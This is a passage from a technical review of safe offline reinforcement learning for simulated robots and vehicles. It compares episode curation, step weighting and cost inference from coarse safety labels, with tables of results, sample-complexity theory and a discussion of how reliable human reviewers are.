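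The policy then learns to make desirable episodes more likely and undesirable ones less likely. Reversing behaviour cloning for the undesirable episodes would be unstable. Cloning maximises the logarithm of each recorded action's probability, and that logarithm has no lower bound, so training could keep gaining indefinitely by pushing one undesirable action's probability towards zero. TraC avoids this by scoring episodes with an S-shaped curve, in nearly the same way as PReSa later scored segments. The curve flattens at both ends, so lowering one action's probability soon brings no further gain.

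In the table, each cell gives the average reward, the average cost as a multiple of the limit, and the number of tasks within the limit:

| Tasks | Clone all episodes | Clone safe episodes | TraC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 in SafetyGym | 0.46 / 3.03 / 6 | 0.34 / 0.75 / 17 | 0.40 / 0.92 / 17 |
| 8 in BulletGym | 0.64 / 3.36 / 1 | 0.52 / 0.82 / 6 | 0.61 / 0.55 / 8 |
| 9 in MetaDrive | 0.42 / 2.06 / 0 | 0.18 / 0.58 / 8 | 0.53 / 0.55 / 9 |

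TraC recovered most of the lost reward, and in the driving tasks it got higher reward than cloning all the episodes did. In tests on three tasks, training on desirable episodes alone gave high reward and fairly low cost, and adding undesirable episodes improved the result. Training on undesirable episodes alone produced policies with very low reward and sometimes very high cost, because examples of what to avoid don't show a robot how to do the task.

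TraC doesn't need labels showing which step went wrong, but it does need the total reward of every episode and a safe or unsafe label for each one. Cloning all the safe episodes doesn't require the rewards, but it requires just as many safety labels, and labelling a large archive takes a lot of reviewing.

### Scoring episodes from comparisons

Haroon and Fleming try to select safe episodes without labelling them all. Their method, certified safety curation, uses 1,000 comparison labels per task to rank the episodes and 200 episode labels to check the ranking.

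Each comparison records which of two 30-step clips was safer. A neural network, again trained with the Bradley–Terry model, learns to give each state a value so that the safer clip has the higher total. Its input includes only the states, not the actions. An episode's score is the average value of its states, and the method clones the episodes whose scores exceed a threshold.

Averaging matters because the comparisons constrain only each clip's total, so two networks can agree on nearly every clip and still disagree about single steps. On nine of the tasks, the network ordered 80% to 100% of unseen clip pairs correctly. But when Haroon and Fleming retrained it from different starting points and listed the top 1% of transitions each time, the overlap between lists was as low as 39%. Over an episode of hundreds of steps, most of the noise in single steps cancels out.

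All the labels came from a simulated reviewer, and the comparisons were easier than they would be in practice. The clips came from episodes in the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of the archive, which a developer without a cost function could not identify.

### Testing the selection

To choose the threshold, Haroon and Fleming draw 200 episodes at random from the archive and label each one as within or over budget. They then test a series of thresholds, starting with the strictest, which keeps the top 15% of episodes. The user sets two limits in advance. In the main experiments, at most 25% of the selected episodes may be unsafe, and the chance of wrongly certifying a selection that exceeds this limit may be at most 10%.

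About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes will fall in the top 15%. If exactly a quarter of the selection were unsafe, a sample of 30 would contain four or fewer unsafe episodes about 9.8% of the time, and five or fewer about 20% of the time. The selection therefore passes only if at most four of the 30 are unsafe. The actual test adjusts for the size of the archive, which changes these figures slightly. If the selection passes, the method tries the next threshold, which keeps the top 20%, and continues until a test fails. It then returns the last threshold that passed.

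Four in 30 is 13%, so a selection has to be much cleaner than the 25% limit to pass reliably:

| True share of unsafe episodes | Chance that at most 4 of 30 are unsafe |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 15% | 52% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 25% | 10% |

If even the strictest threshold fails, the method issues no certificate, which Haroon and Fleming call a refusal. It still returns a selection, marked as uncertified. It uses the 200 labels to estimate cautiously what fraction of the archive is safe, then keeps the highest-scoring episodes, up to that fraction of the archive.

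The guarantee requires that the 200 labels be correct and that the draw be random and made after the scores are fixed. It holds even if the ranking is poor, because misleading comparisons would put more unsafe episodes among the top-scoring ones, and that set would usually fail the test.

The guarantee's 10% is the chance that the method issues a certificate *and* the certificate is wrong. The chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be much higher. Haroon and Fleming measured this by repeating the draw thousands of times. In PointGoal1, 65% of draws produced a certificate, and 7% of those certificates were wrong. In the harder PointGoal2, only 5% of draws produced one, and every one was wrong, because more than a quarter of even the top 15% of episodes were unsafe. The guarantee held in both cases, since fewer than 10% of all draws produced a wrong certificate. A developer should therefore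 trust a certificate less when draws from the archive seem unlikely to produce one.

The certificate covers the training set and does not directly show whether the policy is safe. A quarter of a certified set may still be unsafe, and even a policy cloned from a set with only safe episodes may make mistakes that no recorded driver made.

### Results on fifteen tasks

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on fifteen simulated robot tasks, counting a policy as safe if its average cost was within budget:

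| Method | Safety labels used | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Clone all episodes | none | 2 |
| Clone all truly safe episodes | one for every episode | 12 |
| Certified safety curation | 1,000 comparisons and 200 episode labels | 12 |
| Classifier trained on episode labels, then cloning | 200 episode labels | 11 |
| Clone all truly safe segments | one for every segment | 2 |
| Direct preference learning (CPL) | 1,000 comparisons | 4 |
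| Constrained decision transformer (CDT) | true cost of every step | 5 |

Certified curation matched full episode labelling with a small fraction of the episode labels. But the certificate accounts for only part of this result, because the method certified only four tasks. In the other eight successes, the policy trained on an uncertified selection of episodes and proved safe in testing, so a developer who could not run the policy would not have known it was safe.

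The classifier casts serious doubt on the need for comparison labels. It trains directly on the 200 episode labels, with no comparisons, and does nearly as well. Labels used for training can't also test the selection, so Haroon and Fleming also tried a version that trained on 100 labels and tested on the other 100. This version earned certificates in 9% of runs, against 11% for the full method. The 1,000 comparisons therefore yielded one more safe task and hardly any more certificates.

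The tasks may be easy to judge. When the classifier received only a hundredth of the states in each labelled episode, it still kept ten tasks within budget, which suggests that a few simple features, such as speed or distance to a hazard, reveal most of the danger.

Curation also reduced reward. In PointGoal1, cloning every episode gave a reward of 17.5 and a cost of 36.9, over the budget of 25, while certified curation gave a reward of 7.2 and a cost of 8.7. In PointButton1, which the method did not certify, reward fell from 7.5 to about zero.

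A policy cloned from mostly safe episodes can still exceed its cost budget. In Swimmer, where a swimming robot has a speed limit, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, yet the cloned policy had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Swimmer was not one of the four certified tasks, but 14.5% would satisfy the 25% limit. Even cloning only the truly safe Swimmer episodes gave a cost of 36.8. Cloning the truly safe episodes also exceeded the budget in PointButton2 and PointCircle2, and no selection that Haroon and Fleming tried for their method solved either task.

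A policy can also stay within budget on average and still exceed it in some episodes. Across all fifteen tasks, Haroon and Fleming found with 90% confidence that at most 22% of test episodes went over budget with certified curation, compared with 63% for cloning everything. They also ran each finished policy for 2,000 new episodes and could certify its average cost in ten tasks. This gives a stronger assurance about the policy but requires running it first.

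A certified set can also be used to train a different learner. CDT is a sequence model that takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs. Trained on all the records, it exceeded the budget in all eight Goal and Button tasks, however low the target cost. Haroon and Fleming retrained it on certified selections from the four certified tasks, and all 36 runs stayed within budget. In CarGoal1, its cost fell from 36.9 to 6.8, but its reward also fell from 26.1 to 7.5. With a looser limit of 40% unsafe episodes, CDT's cost in PointGoal1 rose to 41.5, higher than with no selection. Because CDT targets high reward, it tends to imitate the unsafe, high-reward episodes that remain.

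### Selecting episodes or weighting steps

A developer could instead keep every episode and train the policy to copy the safer steps more strongly. In *advantage-weighted regression*, each transition gets a weight that grows exponentially with how much better its action did than the learner predicted. This would let the policy learn from the good parts of unsafe episodes.

Haroon and Fleming argue that weighted copying also breaks up safe behaviour. Going round a stopped lorry takes several coordinated steps, such as braking early, waiting for a gap and pulling out slowly. Because it blends steps from many drivers, the policy may brake like a careful driver and then pull out like a hurried one.

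They prove this for a simple corridor. At each step, the robot takes either a safe or a risky action, and the budget allows no risky ones. A fifth of the recorded episodes come from an expert who always acts safely. The rest come from a policy that acts safely 70% of the time, so 76% of all recorded actions are safe. If safe actions get 20 times the weight of risky ones, the cloned policy acts safely with probability

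(0.76 × 20) ÷ (0.76 × 20 + 0.24) = 0.984

at every step. That sounds good, but the errors accumulate over a long corridor:

| Length of corridor | Chance of no risky action, unweighted cloning | Weighted 20 to 1 | Weighted 400 to 1 | Cloning only the safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 6% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| 100 steps | almost 0 | 21% | 92% | 100% |
| 1,000 steps | almost 0 | almost 0 | 45% | 100% |

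The proof depends on the weights having an upper limit. A learner that knew the exact costs could effectively delete risky actions by giving them zero weight, and would then be perfectly safe in a corridor of any length. So the example shows that mildly favouring safe steps is not enough, but it does not rule out strictly filtering steps.

To see what happens with exact costs in practice, Haroon and Fleming weighted the transitions in nine tasks using three different values: the one learned from comparisons, the true cost of each step, and the true future cost. Each cell gives reward and then cost:

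| Task (budget) | Steps weighted by learned value | By true step cost | By true future cost | Certified curation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (20) | 544 / 0 | 2,721 / 235 | 2,734 / 297 | 2,124 / 3 |
| Ant (20) | 2,293 / 0 | 2,929 / 169 | 2,948 / 251 | 2,499 / 1 |
| Hopper (20) | 76 / 18 | 817 / 85 | 968 / 64 | 998 / 3 |
| PointGoal1 (25) | 13.7 / 22.1 | 18.4 / 35.0 | 18.1 / 32.8 | 7.2 / 8.7 |
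| PointGoal2 (25) | 6.7 / 50.0 | 15.4 / 83.7 | 14.5 / 73.6 | 6.2 / 20.8 |
| Within budget, of all nine | 7 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

Exact costs clearly did not fix step weighting. But weighting by the learned value (first column) kept seven of the nine tasks within budget, only one fewer than selecting episodes, which weakens the general claim. Its main problem in HalfCheetah and Hopper was low reward. The learned value probably helps because it spreads the danger over the states leading up to a violation, whereas a true step cost stays at zero until the violation happens.

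Other versions of step weighting did better than those in the two exact-cost columns. When Haroon and Fleming used true future costs to score each possible action, instead of only the state, five of the nine tasks came within budget. In PointGoal1, sharper weights on the learned value brought the cost down to 16.4 with a reward of 10.8, which is more reward than cloning the selected episodes earned but a smaller margin below the budget. No version of step weighting that they tried met the budget in CarGoal2 or PointGoal2.

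The strongest contrary evidence comes from a method that Haroon and Fleming cite but do not test. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) also clone weighted transitions, and report that, of the methods they compared, only theirs met the safety requirement in every task. They estimate the states from which the robot can still avoid every future violation. In those states, the policy may take only actions that keep it there, and it prefers those with higher reward. Elsewhere, it minimises the coming violation. This is close to the strict filter that the corridor proof leaves open, but it still needs step labels because it requires a safety measurement for every recorded state.

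The segment result is similarly limited. Cloning truly safe segments kept only two of fifteen tasks within budget, probably partly because a quiet stretch just before a collision counts as safe. In the PReSa experiments by Gong and colleagues, cloning safe segments also did worse than cloning safe episodes, staying within budget in 7 of 17 listed tasks compared with 13. But PReSa itself stayed within budget in 14 tasks using segment labels, so the problem is cloning safe segments alone, not using segment labels.

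None of this settles whether selecting episodes beats inferring step costs. CDT and two other constrained learners had the true costs and stayed within budget on at most five of the fifteen tasks, so better cost inference would not have been enough for them. But Haroon and Fleming did not test PReSa, OSIL or the cost redistribution of Gelo and colleagues. SafeMIL, by Burnwal and colleagues, combines the two approaches by inferring step costs and using them only to weight whole episodes. Gelo and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative for anyone with stop labels, which is to clone the episodes that no supervisor halted.

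## How many episodes must be reviewed, and which ones?

Inferring step costs and cloning safe episodes both require somebody to review enough episodes, including enough unsafe ones. The number needed depends on how rare violations are and on whether the labels will be used to train a policy or to check one.

### When violations are rare

If one episode in 1,000 contains a violation, a reviewer who picks episodes at random has to watch about 100,000 of them to find 100 violations. Even at 86 seconds per episode, that takes almost 2,400 hours.

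Showing that a policy seldom violates its limits also takes many episodes. If the true violation rate is p, the chance that n randomly drawn episodes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 episodes, that chance is just under 5%. A developer who reviews 3,000 random episodes and finds no violation can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. The general shortcut is 3 ÷ n, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean episodes. Each violation found raises the limit:

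| Violations in 3,000 random episodes | Upper limit on the rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 3 | 0.26% |

### Labels for training and labels for checking

Training labels can come from any episodes that teach the learner something, so a developer may search for unsafe episodes and skip thousands of uneventful ones. Labels for checking the finished policy must come from a random sample of that policy's own episodes, run under the conditions in which it will be used. The 200 random labels in certified safety curation check only the training set, not the finished policy.

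Testing several policies until one passes also weakens the evidence that the passing policy is safe. Suppose a developer tests ten policies in turn, each with a true violation rate of 0.1%, and releases the first to complete 3,000 episodes without a violation. Each policy has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

Published experiments use much smaller checks. Low and colleagues ran each trained policy for 100 new episodes. That is reasonable for comparing average costs with a budget of 25, but a policy with a violation in one of every 1,000 episodes would complete 100 episodes without a violation about 90% of the time.

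### The theory of one total per episode

Rarity sets a minimum number of episodes, but the learner may need many more to work out which steps were at fault. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies how the number needed grows with episode length. In its offline setting, each episode has H steps, and each step earns a hidden reward between 0 and 1. The learner sees one number per episode, which may be noisy but on average equals the episode's total reward.

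The OPAC method alternates between two operations. It first searches for step rewards whose sums fit the labels, and for a critic consistent with those rewards. If several solutions fit about equally well, it chooses one that rates the current policy poorly compared with the recorded behaviour. This pessimism stops the policy from exploiting gaps in the data. OPAC then increases the policy's probability of taking actions that the critic rates highly.

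Let ε be the acceptable shortfall in total reward compared with the best policy. Ren and Xie prove that OPAC needs on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes if coverage is good, and that no method can improve on this growth rate in the worst case. For step labels, they cite an earlier lower bound of H³/ε² episodes:

| | One total per episode | A label on every step |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes needed | H⁴/ε² | at least H³/ε² |
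| Labels needed | H⁴/ε² | at least H⁴/ε² |
| Effect of doubling H, same ε | 16 times the episodes | at least 8 times |
| Effect of doubling H, same percentage error | 4 times the episodes | at least 2 times |

A learner with totals may thus need H times as many episodes. The second row follows from multiplying the step-label bound by H labels per episode. In the worst case, then, using totals doesn't reduce the number of answers reviewers must give, and somebody has to record more episodes.

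These formulas describe growth and don't predict how many episodes a project needs. In Ren and Xie's proof, the lower bound applies only from 64H² episodes, where H is the episode length. For 200-step episodes, that is 2.56 million episodes. The guaranteed minimum shortfall at that point is 0.024 out of a possible total of 200, which is too small for a developer to notice.

The worst case also has extremely noisy labels. Every label is either 0 or H, and the total reward affects only the chance of getting H. In Ren and Xie's example, each step offers two actions, neither of which affects later states. If the labels were exact totals, 201 suitably varied 200-step episodes would be enough to find the best action at every step, because the learner would only have to solve a set of linear equations.

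The upper bound depends on coverage, which Ren and Xie measure with a number C. C is the largest ratio, across all states, actions and steps, of how often the best policy takes an action in a state to how often the records contain it. If the best policy always merges in front of the lorry and the recorded drivers did so 1% of the time, C is at least 100 and the bound on the number of episodes grows at least a hundredfold. If no recorded driver ever did so, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

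The proof also makes assumptions about the learner's models. The reward model must be able to represent the true step rewards. The critic must be able to represent the value of every policy under consideration, at least approximately, and also the result of each critic update under every candidate reward. Developers cannot verify these conditions for a neural network trained on camera images. The theorem is also about maximising a single total reward, so it doesn't cover a separate safety budget.

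Ren and Xie extend the upper bound to comparison labels. Their bound has the same leading H⁴ growth, multiplied by factors that they call constants but that depend on H. They assume that the reviewer follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which a large difference in reward between two episodes makes the reviewer's answer almost certain, so the answer reveals little about the size of the difference. If one point of reward equals one unit in that model and episodes have only ten steps, one of these factors multiplies the bound by about 44,000. Since this is an upper bound, the true requirement may be much lower.

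### When one bad step decides the label

If a reviewer labels an episode "safe" only when it contains no violation, the label is the product of the step labels (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe) rather than their sum, so one unsafe step makes the episode's label 0. Ren and Xie call this an *all-success* outcome and prove that learning from it can require a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H.

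Their example works like a combination lock. At each of H steps the learner chooses between two actions, only one of which is correct, and the label is 1 only if every choice was correct. The recorded actions are random. With 20 steps, one sequence in 1,048,576 gets a positive label, and all the other records look equally bad. Ren and Xie show that the expected shortfall, as a fraction of the best possible result, is at least

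¼ × (1 − n × 2^(1−H))

for n episodes. Getting it below one eighth takes more than 2^(H−2) episodes, which is 262,144 for 20 steps and about 270 million for 30.

Step labels would solve the same problem with one episode, because each label shows whether the chosen action or the other one was correct. With stop labels, 1,000 random records would typically reveal only about the first ten correct choices, because half of the records fail at the first step and a quarter at the second.

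The label is positive only when an episode contains all the correct actions, and the records include almost no such episodes. Coverage still looks good by the usual measure, because each correct action appears half the time, so C is only 2.

A label of "no violation anywhere" has exactly this form. TraCeS, the method by Low and colleagues, instead uses labels that stay acceptable until the total cost passes 25. Neither of Ren and Xie's lower bounds directly covers a threshold on total cost.

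### Why the experiments work anyway

RLSF, the method by Chirra and colleagues, learned from one "no violation" label per episode in tasks of 500 and 1,000 steps, with only a few thousand episodes. This is consistent with the exponential bound, which proves only that some problems are intractable. The robot tasks could be easier for several reasons.

One assumption is that the data contain many safe episodes as well as many unsafe ones. If each of 200 steps has an independent 0.3% chance of a violation, about 55% of episodes are safe, and the learner can compare the two groups. If each step has a 50% chance, as in the combination lock, the data will almost certainly contain no safe episodes.

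Ren and Xie prove a version of this explanation using two coefficients. The first, κ, is large when very different step labels would produce nearly the same episode labels. In the 20-step lock it is at least 10 million. The second, χ, is large when differences between step labels have almost no effect on the critic's targets. If the estimated chance of completing the rest of the episode safely never falls below v, χ is at most 1/v², or 4 when v is 1/2. When both coefficients are moderate and some further conditions hold, the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with H.

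**The robot tasks may meet these conditions, but this is conjecture**, because neither Chirra and colleagues nor Low and colleagues measured the coefficients. Some safety problems may not meet them. For example, a car that can no longer avoid a crash has no chance of finishing safely, and χ can then be infinite.

Part of the reason may also be that the same rule applies throughout an episode. A speed limit at step 10 is still the limit at step 400, so a neural network can combine evidence from every step, whereas each step of the lock has its own correct action. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Ren and Xie's proof compares only two candidate rules. Even a learner that knew the answer was either "always the first action" or "always the second" would need exponentially many random records.

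Online training may also help by producing safer episodes as the policy improves, but this is also conjecture, and it requires some safe episodes at the start. Chirra and colleagues used step labels for the driving tasks because almost no episodes there would have been safe. The same shortage of safe episodes makes the lock hard.

Finally, many experiments use more than one label per episode. For the lock, the benefit is provable. If a reviewer labels separate segments of k steps, the number of episodes needed grows roughly as 2^k instead of 2^H. For robots, the evidence comes from a test in which Low and colleagues varied the distance between TraCeS's checkpoints, with 1,000 labelled episodes per run. Each cell gives reward and then true cost, against a hidden budget of 25:

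| Task | Every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,522 / 16.3 | 2,767 / 14.3 | 2,803 / 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,086 / 21.3 | 2,131 / 28.3 | 1,991 / 22.6 |
| Hopper | 1,426 / 18.0 | 1,505 / 24.5 | 1,502 / 26.3 |
| Walker2d | 1,657 / 22.6 | 1,398 / 29.6 | 1,380 / 28.0 |

All four policies stayed within budget with checkpoints every 20 steps, but two exceeded it at each wider spacing. Results on Ant improved with fewer labels, so the value of extra checkpoints depends on the task. Low and colleagues suggest that good Walker2d policies operate close to the safety limit, where small errors in the inferred costs matter more.

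### How many episodes the methods used

The main TraCeS experiments give label counts for three methods on the same eight tasks. The baseline is the simpler method that learns a step cost and a budget together.

| Task | TraCeS | RLSF | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 5,830 | 3,244 | 12,000 |
| PointCircle2 | 5,465 | 3,422 | 12,000 |
| CarCircle1 | 4,005 | 7,479 | 12,000 |
| CarCircle2 | 4,341 | 7,601 | 12,000 |
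| Ant | 4,657 | 9,036 | 6,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,749 | 4,349 | 6,000 |
| Hopper | 2,993 | 6,690 | 6,000 |
| Walker2d | 5,735 | 15,227 | 6,000 |
| **Knows the budget?** | no | yes | no |

TraCeS used fewer labelled episodes than RLSF in six of the eight tasks, even though RLSF also had access to the budget. It used fewer than the baseline in all eight. In two of the four corridor tasks that RLSF could not run, TraCeS used more episodes than the baseline (6,521 and 8,832, compared with 6,000).

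These counts understate the amount of reviewing. Each labelled episode in the table has a label every 20 steps, so the 4,657 Ant episodes have up to about 233,000 labels. The counts also leave out the labelled records that Low and colleagues used to train the TraCeS and RLSF cost models before policy training began.

The reviewed share of training was also large. Ten million training steps amount to 10,000 full-length Ant episodes, and the simulated reviewer labelled almost half that number. In CarRun, one of the corridor tasks, it labelled about 88%. RLSF drew the episodes for review from a separate copy of the simulator, so the number labelled could exceed the number of training episodes.

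Chirra and colleagues' own counts for RLSF are often lower, such as 890 episodes in Point Circle and 4,170 in Walker2d, with one label per episode. The two sets of counts are based on different labels and budgets, so neither is a fixed requirement of the method. In Point Goal, however, RLSF needed a label for every step in 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or about 7.9 million labels.

TraCeS can work with fewer episodes. When Low and colleagues capped TraCeS at 1,000 episodes per run, its average cost stayed within budget in all 12 tasks, while the baseline with the same cap stayed within budget in two. The cap mainly reduced reward, by 25% in Walker2d and 13% in Ant. In three tasks, they also gave TraCeS slightly fewer labelled episodes than RLSF. Its reward was about the same as RLSF's or slightly lower in the two PointCircle tasks, and 17% lower in Walker2d.

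### Reviewing what is new

RLSF sends an episode to the reviewer if it contains enough states unlike those in the episodes already reviewed. Two readings of speed and position are almost never identical, so Chirra and colleagues compare states using *SimHash*, which gives similar states the same short code, rather than looking for exact matches.

The program multiplies the list of numbers describing a state by several fixed lists of random numbers, adds up each set of products, and keeps only the signs of the sums as the state's code. For example, if a state is (0.8, −0.3) and the random lists are (0.5, 1.2), (−1.0, 0.4) and (0.3, −0.9), the sums are 0.04, −0.92 and 0.51, so the code is + − +. A table records the codes of states that reviewers have already seen. An episode counts as novel if at least a set number of its states have codes not in the table. Longer codes divide the states more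 finely, so more episodes count as novel.

The number of reviews falls as the policy settles into familiar behaviour, so nobody has to set a schedule. But novelty is an imperfect guide to danger. The code ignores actions, so accelerating towards a junction where earlier episodes braked does not count as novel until it leads to an unfamiliar state. Chirra and colleagues tried including actions and got worse results. The code also keeps only signs, not magnitudes, so (1.6, −0.6) and (0.8, −0.3) have the same code, although the first state might mean twice the speed.

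Chirra and colleagues compared choosing novel episodes for review with choosing at random and with choosing episodes where the cost model was least sure whether steps were safe. Choosing novel episodes worked best, using about 1,950 reviewed episodes against 2,000 for each alternative. Choosing uncertain episodes worked better than choosing at random. Reviewing more episodes early in training also worked better than reviewing at a constant rate. They ran each method three times. In a separate test, the cost model's predictions were less accurate on novel episodes than on familiar ones, which supports the reasoning behind reviewing novel episodes.

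### Reviewing what is uncertain

TraCeS ranks episodes by the uncertainty of their inferred cost. For each step, its network outputs a range of plausible costs instead of a single value. The program adds these up for the episode and computes

relative uncertainty = standard deviation of the total cost ÷ average total cost

An episode with a predicted total of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.08 scores 0.8. One with a total of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores only 0.2, although its standard deviation is 25 times larger. The ranking therefore favours episodes that the model predicts are fairly safe, but with high uncertainty relative to the total. These are a sensible place to look for missed dangers, but the ranking won't find dangerous episodes that the model predicts are safe with little uncertainty. Long episodes also tend to score lower, because independent errors partly cancel.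 If every step has the same predicted mean and standard deviation, an episode four times as long scores half as much.

Low and colleagues compared this ranking with random choice, using 1,000 labelled episodes for each. With random choice, the policy exceeded the cost budget of 25 in two of the 12 tasks, reaching 31.1 in Hopper and 30.8 in BallRun. With the ranking, it stayed within budget in all 12, and its costs in those two tasks were 18.0 and 24.3. The ranking also led to higher reward in ten tasks, though many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Random choice gave the safer policy in five tasks. Ranking by uncertainty seems to prevent some failures, but random review is a reasonable alternative in these simulators, where violations are common.

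### Reviewing what a sensor flags

Random review is much less efficient when violations are rare. A *trigger*, such as the hard-braking rules in the 100-Car study, can then eliminate most of the reviews. Suppose 100 of 100,000 drives include a violation, and a trigger fires in 90 of those 100 and in 2% of the safe drives. It flags 2,088 drives, and a reviewer who watches them all finds 90 violations. Finding 90 at random would take about 90,000 reviews.

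The trigger reduces the number of drives that need review, but the company still has to record all 100,000. The ten missed violations are also unlikely to be a random sample of all violations. A braking trigger misses drivers who follow too closely and never brake, so a cost model trained only on flagged drives may get no examples of tailgating labelled as unsafe.

### How selective review distorts the results

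A developer who estimates the violation rate from those flagged drives gets 90 out of 2,088, or 4.3%, which is 43 times the true rate of 0.1%. Dividing by all 100,000 drives instead gives 0.09%, which is slightly too low because it counts every unflagged drive as safe. If the trigger caught only 30 of the violations, the same calculation would give 0.03%, and the developer could not detect the mistake from the reviewed drives.

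The company can correct for this by reviewing some unflagged drives at random and weighting each one by the number of drives it represents. If it reviews 1,000 of the 97,912 unflagged drives, each stands for about 98, so finding one violation would raise the estimated rate to 0.19%. About nine times in ten, the reviewer would find none. Even with no violations found, up to 0.3% of the unflagged drives could be unsafe at 95% confidence, which allows an overall rate of up to 0.38%. A trigger therefore greatly reduces the number of reviews needed to collect training examples, but showing that the violation rate is low still takes thousands of random reviews.

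Selective review can also distort the inferred costs. In the earlier highway example, a clear road appeared in 540 steps of safe episodes and 240 steps of unsafe ones, so RLSF gave it no cost. If the reviewer had watched every unsafe episode but only a third of the safe ones, the counts would be 180 and 240. The estimated chance that a clear road is safe would fall from 0.69 to 0.43, and RLSF would treat driving on a clear road as a violation.

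If the reviewed third was a random sample, counting each of those safe episodes three times would restore the original estimate. Novelty and uncertainty rankings don't allow this correction, because they give some episodes no chance of review. A developer who uses them needs a separate random sample to find out how common each kind of episode is.

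## How far can the reviewers be trusted?

Most experiments on learning from coarse labels use a simulated reviewer, a program that computes each label from the simulator's true cost function. Chirra and colleagues, Low and colleagues, Gelo and colleagues, and Haroon and Fleming all obtained their main results this way. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that people often give noisier labels and call for experiments with human reviewers.

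Human reviewers get tired, miss brief events and disagree about what is acceptable, unlike a simulated reviewer, which has exact positions and speeds and applies one standard throughout. Human reviewers also see only what the cameras recorded. In SHRP 2, the large American study of ordinary driving, all the cameras were in the participant's own car, so reviewers usually learned little about what other drivers were doing. If another vehicle almost hit the side of that car, there might be no hard braking or swerving for a sensor to detect, and the only trace might be the participant pressing the incident button.

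### Adding errors to simulated labels

Some researchers corrupt simulated labels to see how much error a method can tolerate. On their highway task, Gelo and colleagues first moved the stop label in each unsafe episode up to 15 steps earlier or later. In a separate test, they flipped the labels of a random 20% of episodes, removing the stop label from unsafe ones and placing one at a random step in safe ones. They kept the budget they had chosen with clean labels and trained each method three times. Both kinds of error affected RCI's violation rate less than they affected the rates of the sparse and hazard methods. The paper gives the rates only in a chart, and three runs allow only a rough comparison.

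Supervisors need time to react, so late stop labels are probably more common than early ones. But Gelo and colleagues cut each unsafe record at the violation and kept the shifted labels within the record, so their test seems to have excluded late labels. The 20% test also used records with many unsafe episodes. In an archive of 10,000 episodes with only 100 unsafe ones, flipping 20% of the labels would result in 2,060 episodes flagged as unsafe, of which 80 would be flagged correctly.

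Low and colleagues flipped each of TraCeS's checkpoint labels with a fixed probability, using 1,000 labelled episodes per run. The table gives the average true cost of the finished policies, against a hidden budget of 25:

| Task | No errors | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
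| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that TraCeS is robust to moderate noise. That fits three of the four tasks, but in Hopper the cost was already 36% over budget with 5% of labels wrong. With 20% wrong, three tasks were over budget, and the results varied widely between runs. Labelling errors also reduced reward, by 37% in AntRun at the highest error rate. Low and colleagues' explanation is that noisy labels make the predicted chance of a violation more variable, which makes the Jensen condition stricter and the policy more cautious, but Hopper's policy became less safe.

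Independent label flips are also easier to handle than most human errors. A 1,000-step episode has 50 checkpoint labels, so at a 5% error rate about two or three are wrong, and the rest still show roughly where the violation happened. A person who misses a violation at step 400 will probably mark every later checkpoint as acceptable, leaving no correct label after the violation to expose the mistake.

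### When the standard itself differs

Reviewers can also be consistent but too lenient. Low and colleagues repeated four tasks with a simulated reviewer that accepted a total cost of up to 50 instead of 25:

| Task | Policy's cost, reviewer accepts 25 | Policy's cost, reviewer accepts 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.5 | 38.9 |
| Hopper | 17.1 | 47.9 |
| AntRun | 21.4 | 43.9 |
| CarRun | 23.3 | 49.9 |

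TraCeS met both standards, and when the reviewer became more lenient, the policy's cost roughly doubled in three tasks and nearly tripled in Hopper. The method should do this, but it means the finished policy is only as careful as the person who labelled its training data. If a developer pools labels from a strict and a lenient reviewer, the cost model gets contradictory labels for every episode that only the lenient reviewer would accept. Low and colleagues also warn that reviewers may become stricter over time, which may require recalibration.

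Chirra and colleagues tried to limit such differences by having reviewers label a segment unsafe if it contained even one unsafe step. They expected reviewers to be less consistent if they counted the unsafe steps or used their own judgment, so they rejected both options. TraCeS is meant for the kind of overall judgment they avoided.

### A study with human labels

Low and colleagues also ran a small study with real human labels. A reviewer watched HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and marked an episode as a violation if the runner fell within 150 steps. The policies trained on these safety labels with no task reward. Each method had three runs, with 100 labelled episodes per run. The reviewer then judged ten test episodes from each policy without knowing which method had produced them.

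TraCeS's policies stayed upright in 20 of 30 test episodes, compared with 15 for RLSF and 10 for the simpler method that learns a cost and a budget together. The five-episode lead over RLSF could easily be due to chance. The study did not include a comparison with 100 simulated labels, so it cannot separate the effect of human mistakes from that of having so few labels.

A fall is also one of the easiest violations to see. In the main HalfCheetah experiments, the runner breaks the rule by exceeding a speed limit for more than 25 steps in total, which a person could hardly judge by eye. The human study replaced this rule with one that people can apply without measurement or knowledge of context, and with little judgment. It therefore provides little evidence about hazards such as tailgating or a slightly excessive dose, on which two careful people might disagree.

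### How often reviewers agree

Studies of ordinary driving give a better idea of how people judge subtle hazards. The 100-Car study's reviewers had a kappa score of 0.65 on a fairly basic question, whether an event was valid. SHRP 2 tested its crash and near-crash reviewers every two months or so against answers agreed by senior staff. The reviewers matched 88% of those answers on average. When they coded the same event again in a later test, they matched their own earlier answers 91% of the time.

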